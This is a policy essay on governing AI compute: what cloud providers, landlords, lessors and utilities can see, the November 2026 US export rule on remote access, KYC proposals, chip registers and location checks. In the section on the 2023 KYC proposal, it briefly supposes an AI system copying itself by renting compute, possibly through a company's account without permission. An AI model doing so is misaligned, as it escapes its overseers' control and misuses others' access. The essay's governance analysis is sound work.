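An electricity bill is poor evidence of what a data centre's machines are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats the load behind one meter as the sum of a main training run and many smaller jobs, and the utility sees only the total. Some owners will need little from a utility. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres. A site with its own gas plant still needs fuel and probably environmental permits, but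 a regulator can't rely on the local grid operator to report or disconnect it.

After that, the chips may run for years without giving anyone outside the company a reason to make a record. They become visible again only if the owner sells them and the seller, the buyer or a broker reports the sale. A chip register would add a duty to report transfers, and location checks could show whether the hardware had moved.

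### Arrangements between renting and owning

Many companies own their servers but keep them in a data centre that someone else runs, an arrangement called colocation. The operator knows who the customer is, how much electricity the servers use and who enters the building, and it can switch off the power. It has no access to the software, so it can only guess from the electricity use what the servers are doing.

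In whole-server rental, often called "bare metal", the provider owns the servers but the customer installs and controls all the software. Heim and colleagues say this makes it difficult for the provider to measure how busy the chips are. The provider still has its billing records and controls its network, so it can measure how much compute it supplies better than it can identify what the customer uses it for.

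A long reserved contract lets the customer rely on the capacity more, and the provider may have to wait longer before withdrawing it for commercial reasons, but the contract doesn't change what the provider can measure. A customer with a firm three-year contract is in some ways more secure than an owner whose lender can seize the chips after a missed payment.

A lease from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is legally a rental but works much more like ownership. In January 2026 Apollo (2026) announced $3.5 billion of financing for a fund that was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia chips, and leasing it to xAI, now SpaceXAI. According to State Street, a new SPV buys the chips directly from the manufacturer and leases them for five years on a "triple-net" basis, which normally means that the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent. The SPV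 has legal title, but the tenant operates the machines. A law requiring the "provider" to monitor its customer would therefore achieve little if the provider were the SPV, which may have no engineers and no technical connection to the hardware. This problem could matter more in future, because Nvidia has announced partnerships with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure.

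Finally, a company can run agents without owning or renting chips. It sends requests to a model developer, which runs the model on chips it owns or rents. The developer can count the tokens each account uses and, if its privacy terms allow, read the requests and answers. It may therefore know far more about the agents' work than a cloud provider would. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of compute providers. The November 2026 rule partly includes them. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies.

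### Four ways to obtain 5,000 H100s

Suppose a firm with no links to a restricted country wants 5,000 H100s to run agents. Together the chips have about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and on the illustrative figures used earlier they could support 50,000 agents. The firm could buy the chips, lease them from an SPV, put its own chips in another company's building, or rent 2,500 from each of two cloud providers.

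| How the firm gets the chips | Outside party | What that party knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them for its own site | Chip seller | Buyer, number of chips, delivery address | Refuse the sale, but do little after delivery |
| Buys them for its own site | Electricity supplier | Site and a demand of about 7 MW | Disconnect the site, if the law or contract allows |
| Leases them from an SPV | SPV and its lenders | Tenant, number of chips, and location if the lease requires it | Repossess the chips after a default, probably over weeks or months |
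| Puts its own chips in another firm's building | Landlord | Tenant, power use, visitors, amount of network traffic | Cut power or network access in minutes, if the law or contract allows |
| Rents from two clouds | Each cloud | Account holder, its own 2,500 chips, hours of use, power and traffic | Close its own account in minutes, if the law or contract allows |

The firm knows what all 5,000 chips are doing and can stop them at once, though in the last case it must use both clouds' systems to do so. The outside parties may not know that the chips are running agents.

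Each cloud supplies about 39.6 million TPP. If a domestic law required a report above 50 million, a buyer of all 5,000 chips would have to file one, but the two clouds would not unless the law added their shares together. A threshold of 12 million would apply to each cloud's share on its own. Heim and Egan propose that providers compare customers who are approaching a threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names common to two lists without revealing the others. The comparison would work only if the firm used the same identity at both clouds or both had traced it to the same beneficial owner.

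The firm could also combine these arrangements, for example by leasing chips from an SPV and placing them in a landlord's building. The SPV would have records of the number of chips, the landlord would have records of their power use, and an investigator would need both sets of records to connect the chips to the firm.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Having cloud companies supervise compute gives more power to companies that are already powerful, some of which compete with their own customers. Musk said SpaceX might need Colossus's capacity back if compute became very scarce. If the law also required providers to suspend suspicious customers, a provider could use that duty as an excuse to cut off a rival. It would be safer to have a regulator decide on suspensions, except in emergencies, and to give customers a quick appeal.

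Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their proposals cover only very large workloads and the providers able to host them. They also acknowledge that new duties could keep smaller companies out and strengthen the largest cloud providers. Either could happen, depending on where the threshold is set, because many small providers could supply 758 H100s but few could host a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

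In-house compute is a more serious gap in supervision through cloud providers. When the developer and the provider are the same company, as at Google, or have close financial ties, they have little reason to report each other. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections and perhaps licences for providers. Without such measures, this supervision would constrain a company that rents compute, such as Anthropic, more than one that owns it, such as Google.

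Customers may also object that monitoring would expose trade secrets or help governments spy on them. Heim and colleagues give this worry some basis, noting that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They reply that providers can estimate the type and amount of work from records they mostly hold already, without opening customers' files, and need to report only large users or suspected violations. They also hope that "confidential computing", which isolates code and data inside protected hardware, will let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest.

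This is a good reply for a few companies training very large models, but a weaker one for agent workforces. A government would need to see the agents' instructions, messages or accounts to know what they were doing, and the proposal would leave those private.

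## Identity checks and licences for rented compute

Cloud companies hold many of the records that a regulator would want, but in 2023 no US law required them to verify who their AI customers were. Banks have long been subject to know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to establish who is opening an account and watch for signs of crime. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI compute.

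### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers whose total compute use, measured in operations, exceeds a threshold. Providers could work out each customer's total from billing records. The government would set the threshold with industry and revise it as training became more efficient. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the customer in the previous section who rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days would be just above it.

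The provider would have to collect information about these customers, look for fraud and keep records. It would report customers to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, which could also require it to refuse service to entities of concern. If the profiles described only suppliers to foreign armies, a domestic billionaire could rent any amount of compute without being reported.

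Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese companies' use of American cloud services. A provider can cut off access to rented chips, whereas a country can collect exported chips in small lots and combine them. Under a ban, they argued, American cloud companies would lose market share while China built up its own capacity or found other suppliers. They preferred monitoring all large customers and refusing large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence.

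The proposal covers training but not the running of finished models, so an agent workforce could grow very large without triggering it. Egan and Heim do mention that an AI system trying to copy itself might try to rent more compute. A provider that had to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity could turn it away. However, this check would do little against an agent that used a real company's account, with or without the company's permission.

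In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower scheme. US companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and foreign firms that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal relied on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but the November 2026 rule does not include them.

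### How the November 2026 rule works

The new rule is a response to a change in where AI chips were going. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the most advanced chips as the United States tightened its limits on sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy these chips but could apparently rent them lawfully in neighbouring countries. Import figures can't show how much of the demand came from such rentals and how much from smuggling or local customers.

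The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" restricted companies with access to more than 12 million TPP in total, as quoted in National Law Review. On this wording, a data centre that already supplies a Chinese company above the threshold may be unable to buy more chips without a licence, even if the chips are for another customer.

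It takes little hardware to exceed 12 million TPP. By National Law Review's calculation, 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips would do so, as would four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks. The threshold measures capacity, so it works quite differently from the one Egan and Heim proposed. At the 34% efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, but they could support thousands of agents from the first day. A capacity threshold is therefore better for limiting agent workforces, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this one with advanced models in mind.

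BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole. A digital link is enough, and the term covers sites that balance workloads or copy data between them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two of its own connected buildings.

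Law firms describe how compute counts towards the threshold in slightly different ways, and the difference could matter a good deal. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests adding their access together. Katten refers to compute supplied to a single restricted company and advises data centres to keep a total for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s at one site, their combined total of about 14.2 million TPP would exceed the threshold, but each company would have only 4.7 million.

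The restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia and Iran. Katten names 24 countries in it, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22.

Suppose a server company wants to supply a data centre in Norway, where a Swiss firm rents 900 H100s. The seller must identify the data centre's customers as well as its operator. The sale needs a licence if the Swiss firm's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing. Katten explains that it also needs one if the Swiss firm is independent but is using the chips to train models for a company in Beijing, to take part in such training, or to provide models to that company. It is less clear whether the sale would need a licence if the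 Swiss firm ran agents for the Beijing company and sold it only their finished work.

If the data centre refuses to name its customers, perhaps because its contracts forbid it, the rule presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they now need. The presumption is probably the strongest part of the rule. BIS has few ways to make a Norwegian data centre hand over its customer list, but the data centre has to satisfy the seller if it wants more chips.

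The seller must also warn the buyer in writing that later supplying restricted companies above the threshold would require a licence. US companies that run overseas data centres must comply too, since WilmerHale finds no exception for them.

Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027 by a simple count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule leaves unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no answer when the period ends. BIS will consider applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh.

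Some existing arrangements may not qualify for the 90 days. BIS now maintains that a 2023 control in section 744.23 already required a licence if a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The two tests can give opposite results, as the table shows for a Chinese company renting H100s overseas.

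| What the Chinese company rents | Its capacity | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 chips | 9.5 million TPP | No | Yes |
| 2,000 of 20,000 chips | 31.7 million TPP | Yes | No |
| 6,000 of 10,000 chips | 95.0 million TPP | Yes | Yes |
| 700 of 5,000 chips at each of two unlinked data centres | 11.1 million TPP at each | No | No |

National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover compute rented from a data centre inside the United States, because the chips have not left the country. On that reading, a Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia would not need one under this rule to rent them in Texas. Under the identity checks proposed in 2024, the American provider would at least have known who the customer was.

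### Headquarters or ownership

Law firms disagree about whether the rule covers a company that has its headquarters in Singapore but is owned by people in China. Jones Day reads the licence requirement as applying to companies located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled from a restricted country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a narrower requirement, which covers companies headquartered there and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Most of the other firms repeat BIS's wording about headquarters and ultimate parents.

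The disagreement seems to come from the rule using different criteria for licensing and due diligence. BIS's summary states the licence requirement in terms of headquarters. For due diligence, under a note to section 744.24, BIS expects the data centre to check whether any customer is subject to "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a restricted country. According to National Law Review, BIS says this check is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. On this reading, Chinese ownership obliges the seller to investigate but does not by itself trigger the licence requirement.

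The two readings would give different results in some real cases. Suppose a Chinese citizen personally owns 80% of a Singapore company that has no parent company and rents 2,000 H100s in Norway. The supplier needs a licence under Jones Day's reading but probably not under the headquarters test, provided the company is actually run from Singapore and not just registered there. A cautious supplier will apply for a licence anyway or refuse the business, so the wider reading may prevail in practice even if it is wrong. That would also affect Chinese emigrants who have no connection with the Chinese government.

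### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. A system that generates text, pictures, software or other new content does not qualify. BIS considers that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must still report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made.

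Katten found that the rule contradicts itself about how long the exception lasts. The regulatory text sets no time limit, but according to the explanatory preamble, data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. American courts normally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, so a company could argue that the exception is permanent. Relying on that argument to build a data centre would be unwise until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clears up the contradiction. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* links to instructions for claiming the exclusions but warns that these may change.

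The exception would be hard to enforce even if BIS settled how long it lasts. The definition requires that a company design and use the system exclusively for making recommendations, but the chips can switch to other work as soon as someone loads different software. Since a provider often can't tell which model it is hosting, it would mostly have to rely on what the customer says. The companies most likely to claim the exception are also well placed to misuse it, because large social media companies need recommender systems and often develop generative models as well.

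### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS believes that chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be passed on to a prohibited user. It will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

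Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption covers only the shipment, so the American company, like any other, still needs a licence under the data-centre provision to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

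The five countries join about 40 that already needed licences for these chips, by Legal 500's count. The United Arab Emirates has easier terms. BIS applies a presumption of approval to most applications to send chips there, and some recipients it has cleared in advance need no licence. Commerce also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives Malaysia a reason to inspect its own data centres, and those inspections might achieve more than having American officials read paperwork from abroad.

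### Whether supplying computing power is an export

Lawyers question whether BIS had the authority to do all this. BIS advised in 2009 that the export rules don't cover providing computing capacity, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software that a foreign customer used over the internet without downloading it. On this view, when a Chinese company rents chips in Norway, the chips stay in Norway and the company receives only the results of their calculations.

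BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It mainly argues that the licence requirement applies to the chips, not the service. The US government often makes exports depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, so it can block the export of a chip to a data centre that will work for a restricted company. For chips that are already abroad, BIS relies on the term "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations have long defined as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. It argues that a data centre makes such a transfer when it takes on a prohibited customer.

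The argument is fairly strong for new sales, because a physical chip crosses a border and the seller knows where it is going. It is weaker for a chip that a Norwegian company bought lawfully years ago, because the chip stays where it is when a new customer logs in, and the company that needs the licence may never have dealt with anyone in the United States. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt existing data centres from.

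BIS's position is hardest to defend when applied to past conduct. The 2023 control covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now reads those words as including chips in other countries if they mostly serve a Chinese company remotely. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly say this. American courts are reluctant to let an agency punish people for conduct it had not clearly forbidden, and BIS's published advice had suggested that this conduct was allowed.

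Critics can also point out that, according to WilmerHale, BIS urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new statute. This counts against BIS but does not settle the matter, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. A court will look mainly at the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act also exempts export-control rules from the usual procedure for challenging an agency's decisions in court, so courts may not decide whether BIS has this power until it tries to penalise someone. Until then, most companies will probably comply, because losing access to American chips would cost them more than losing a few customers.

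### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would largely end the dispute over future cases by extending the 2018 act to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by a very large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it in November. A power over remote access need not depend on where the chips are, so it could also cover a Chinese company renting chips in Texas. BIS can't reach that company by treating a change of customer as a transfer abroad.

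The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licences for sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms exports. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025 after President Trump decided to allow some of these sales, and the committee approved it in January 2026. The bill is mostly a check on the president and would not require any cloud company to identify its customers.

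Congress often puts measures like these into the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Any bill that has not become law, alone or as part of another, lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The remote-access rule doesn't depend on either bill, but without a new statute a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What one provider cannot see

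The last row of the table shows a Chinese company renting 700 H100s at each of two unlinked data centres. If it did the same at ten, it would have 7,000 H100s, or about 111 million TPP, more than nine times the threshold. On the illustrative figures used earlier, it could run 70,000 agents. Even if every provider honestly checked the company's identity and found that it was Chinese, none would need a licence, because each rental would be below the threshold.

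The customer might connect the ten sites with its own software. The sites could then count as linked data centres, since BIS includes digital links, but the providers might not know about the connection. An agent workforce would not need the sites to be connected at all.

Only someone who sees all ten accounts can add them up. Egan and Heim recognised that providers would have to work with each other and the government to prevent this kind of evasion, and they asked the government to explain what US antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. Providers could send their figures to a public office or use the cryptographic matching described in the previous section. Either way, they would have to report customers well below the threshold. To catch a total of 12 million TPP divided equally among ten providers, each would have to report customers at 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s.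 They would also have to report quickly, because a customer could rent the chips for two weeks and leave before a monthly report arrived.

There is no good estimate of the cost, but a rough calculation shows where the money would go. Suppose 200 providers have 5,000 customers above the lower level between them, and checking and reporting each customer costs $4,000 a year. That comes to $20 million. If each provider also needs two compliance staff at $150,000 each, that adds $60 million, and a central office might cost another $10 million. The total of $90 million a year is small for the industry as a whole. But two thirds of it is for compliance staff, a fixed cost that is the same for a provider with five large customers as for one with five hundred, so the scheme would favour the biggest cloud companies.

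The database itself may be the larger drawback. It would show which companies were about to train a new model or expand their use of agents, which competitors, investors and foreign intelligence services would want to know. The matching method reduces this risk because providers learn only about customers they have in common, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct because nobody has a complete list to check.

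### What a rule for domestic renters would need

The November 2026 rule is aimed at foreign companies and doesn't cover how much compute anyone else has. The firm in the previous section, which had no links to a restricted country, could rent 2,500 H100s from each of two overseas clouds, and neither cloud would need a licence even though each would supply more than three times the threshold amount. A useful side effect of the rule is that overseas data centres that want American chips must now find out who owns their customers. But they don't have to send that information to a public register, and the rule doesn't require data centres inside the United States to collect it.

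Congress would probably have to pass a law to create a domestic scheme, since export law doesn't cover an American renting chips in America. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to a law that required banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report some of them. A cloud company that had to record its customers' names, owners and chip-hours would be in a similar position. The case would offer little support for requiring the company to read the instructions given to its customers' agents, which would go much further.

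Congress would then have to decide which domestic customers to check. Nationality would not distinguish between them, so the test would have to be how much compute a customer rents, with all the companies one person controls counted as a single customer. Otherwise the owner of ten companies could rent 700 H100s through each and stay under a threshold of 12 million TPP. That threshold would still cover many ordinary businesses, which may be tolerable if they only have to identify themselves, but not if each of them needs a licence.

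Refusals would be harder. BIS can turn down an application because a company has its headquarters in China, which is fairly easy to establish. A domestic regulator would need some evidence about what the renter had done or was likely to do. Egan and Heim's high-risk profiles could help identify customers for a closer look, such as a new company with no website that pays in advance for thousands of chips. But matching a profile is only a reason to ask questions, because some legitimate start-ups will match it too.

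Checks on renters also miss companies that own their chips. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might keep similar records of their internal use, but leave this for further research. Without such records, a wealthy person or company could avoid the checks by buying chips instead of renting them.

The company that rents the chips often isn't the one using the agents. When a business runs agents on Anthropic's models, the cloud company's customer is Anthropic, and the business appears only in Anthropic's customer records. The November 2026 rule addresses this for restricted companies by also covering firms that supply them with models. A domestic rule aimed at agent workforces would have to do the same for everyone, so model developers would also have to identify their large customers.

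## Registers and licences for owned chips and data centres

People who buy their own chips escape most of the checks that cloud companies carry out. A government could oversee them by keeping a register of chips, requiring a licence to buy the chips or to operate the site that houses them, or making the site's operator file reports. The United States mostly relies on licences to buy, and requires them only for chips that go abroad, so an American who installs 5,000 H100s in Texas does not need one.

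| Instrument | Who applies or files | What the government examines | What happens on resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | The holder, or the seller on its behalf | Serial numbers, holder, location | Someone must report the transfer, or the record goes out of date |
| Licence to buy | The exporter, under US law; a domestic scheme could make the buyer apply | The buyer, its owners, the intended use, the risk that it will pass the chips on | The next transfer may need its own licence |
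| Licence to operate a site | The operator | The building, its security, the machines and perhaps their work | The chips may go only to another licensed site |
| Duty to report on a site | The operator | Nothing in advance; later, figures such as chip numbers and power use | The next report shows fewer chips, but perhaps not where they went |

Beneficial ownership can change without any chips being sold. If an investor buys a company that owns 5,000 H100s, the chips' serial numbers, address and legal owner all stay the same. A register would not show the change unless it recorded the beneficial owner and the company had to report changes of control.

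### Following chips after the first sale

Many chips change hands several times before they are used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some directly and others through server makers such as Dell, a few large distributors, and a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does later unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips, though it is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller is liable under US law even if it is foreign. But BIS would have to notice the violation first, and its licence applications and export filings record past shipments rather than what a site holds today.

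Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a central register of serial numbers and owners, and use it to ask for particular chips back at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office, which would be hard to do if the chip were in another country. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips has gone, the chance that *n* random requests will include at least one missing chip is about:

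1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, 29 requests give a 95% chance of finding out. If only 1% are missing, it takes about 300.

Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to burden owners much, because data centres already remove faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. That supports their view if BIS samples a few chips from each of many owners, but less so if it wants to be confident about one owner. A site with 5,000 chips would normally replace about 22 a year, fewer than the 29 BIS would need to request to detect even a large diversion. The register would also be incomplete unless foreign governments and resellers cooperated. Embassy staff would also need to recognise a chip carrying another chip's serial number.

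### What a location check can prove

Location verification tries to answer a narrower question without moving the chip. An advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key. A "landmark" server at a known place sends it a message, the chip uses its key to sign a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

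maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels roughly 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is probably no more than 500 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China, the nearest part of which is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows much less, because the chip could be 4,000 km away or nearby on a slow network.

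Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could distort the measurements by manipulating the network or taking over a landmark server. The check also works only when the chip is running and connected, so it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, in storage or in another country.

Even a perfect location check would not identify who owns the chip, who is using it or what it is running. A chip in Norway used all day by a company in Beijing would pass. The check is therefore much better suited to stopping smuggling than to limiting private owners, most of whom have no reason to hide which country their data centre is in.

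*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It prefers a centralised system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up the leads. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however many times it changed hands. This amounts to a chip register. Without one, an investigator who located a chip would not know whether it was in the wrong place.

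The electronic part looks fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Inspectors would cost extra, and they can be deceived. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels, so inspectors should test that the machines work in addition to reading their serial numbers.

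### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's requirement

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make checks of this kind compulsory for advanced AI chips abroad. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so the obligation would continue after a resale abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

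The act's effect would depend on what Commerce chose to require. The options include inspections, company statements and timed location signals. Company statements would add little to what BIS can already ask for. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text calls the inspections "periodic", and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But developers have built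 a rudimentary version for the H100, so the feasibility objection is now fairly weak, at least for a system meant to produce leads rather than proof.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

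Nvidia itself now requires some cloud companies to install Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. The requirement first applied to companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia extended it to specialist cloud companies, or "neoclouds", outside the United States. Nvidia will also inspect some deliveries in person.

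The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all of them were among Nvidia's newest, they would make up under 2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not announced penalties for companies that refuse, although it could presumably stop supplying them. It also has a commercial interest in not finding problems with good customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Neither Nvidia's requirement nor the Chip Security Act applies to a private owner who keeps chips in the United States.

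### Licences to buy

Exporters must apply for a licence to send advanced chips from the United States to countries where one is required. According to Mondaq (2026), BIS considers the parties involved and whether the chips might end up in China or help develop military or advanced AI capabilities. A foreign company that re-exports the chips must also apply. Anyone who buys chips abroad knowing that the exporter lacked a required licence also breaks the law, and a data centre can be liable for its tenants' restricted chips.

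The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 5,000 H100s at $31,000 each, that is $310 million. A penalty of that size should deter an established company, but not necessarily a shell company with no other assets.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, now rescinded, would have added a size limit to this system. It capped the total computing power that many countries could import, so BIS might have refused a harmless buyer because others in its country had used up the allowance. The cap would not have stopped one company from taking most of a country's share. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and negotiated separate deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that included security and reporting requirements.

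In March 2026 officials were drafting a scheme that would have covered almost the whole world. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes three levels, measured in GB300s, which were among Nvidia's most powerful chips:

- A shipment of up to 1,000 chips would go through a simplified review and might be exempt from some requirements.
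- A larger installation would need clearance before the exporter applied for a licence. The buyer might have to disclose its business activities and admit US inspectors.
- If one company operated 200,000 chips in one country, that country's government would have to negotiate with Washington and commit to investment in American AI infrastructure.

The middle level combined a licence to buy with something close to a licence to operate. The lowest level would have encouraged buyers to split their purchases into orders of 1,000 chips, unless officials added up the orders of related companies. The top level was partly an industrial policy, since a promise to invest in American data centres does not make a foreign data centre safer. The draft does not appear to have become a rule. Mondaq noted later in 2026 that the administration had still not replaced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule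 adopted none of these three levels.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s, which are older and less powerful than the GB300, to Chinese customers that it approved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, some of them tied to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of the Chinese military. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

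Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the licensed chips would nearly double that total if they were all H200s. But none of the licensed chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. A company may therefore hold a licence for 150,000 chips and own none of them, which is another reason not to treat licence records as a register of owned chips.

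The approvals also show how much a licensing system depends on the officials running it. Congress may now remove some of their discretion through the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is set to be included in the same defence bill. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, to China. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.

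### A treaty that would license the site

The strictest proposal comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site that the government had declared to an international technical body and that inspectors could monitor. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same building, joined by fast links, or working together over a network. A separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would cover clusters with slower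 processors but a lot of memory.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 because they want to prevent large training runs. They would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². If 16 H100s achieve half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the time they need to reach the monitored level is:

10²² ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

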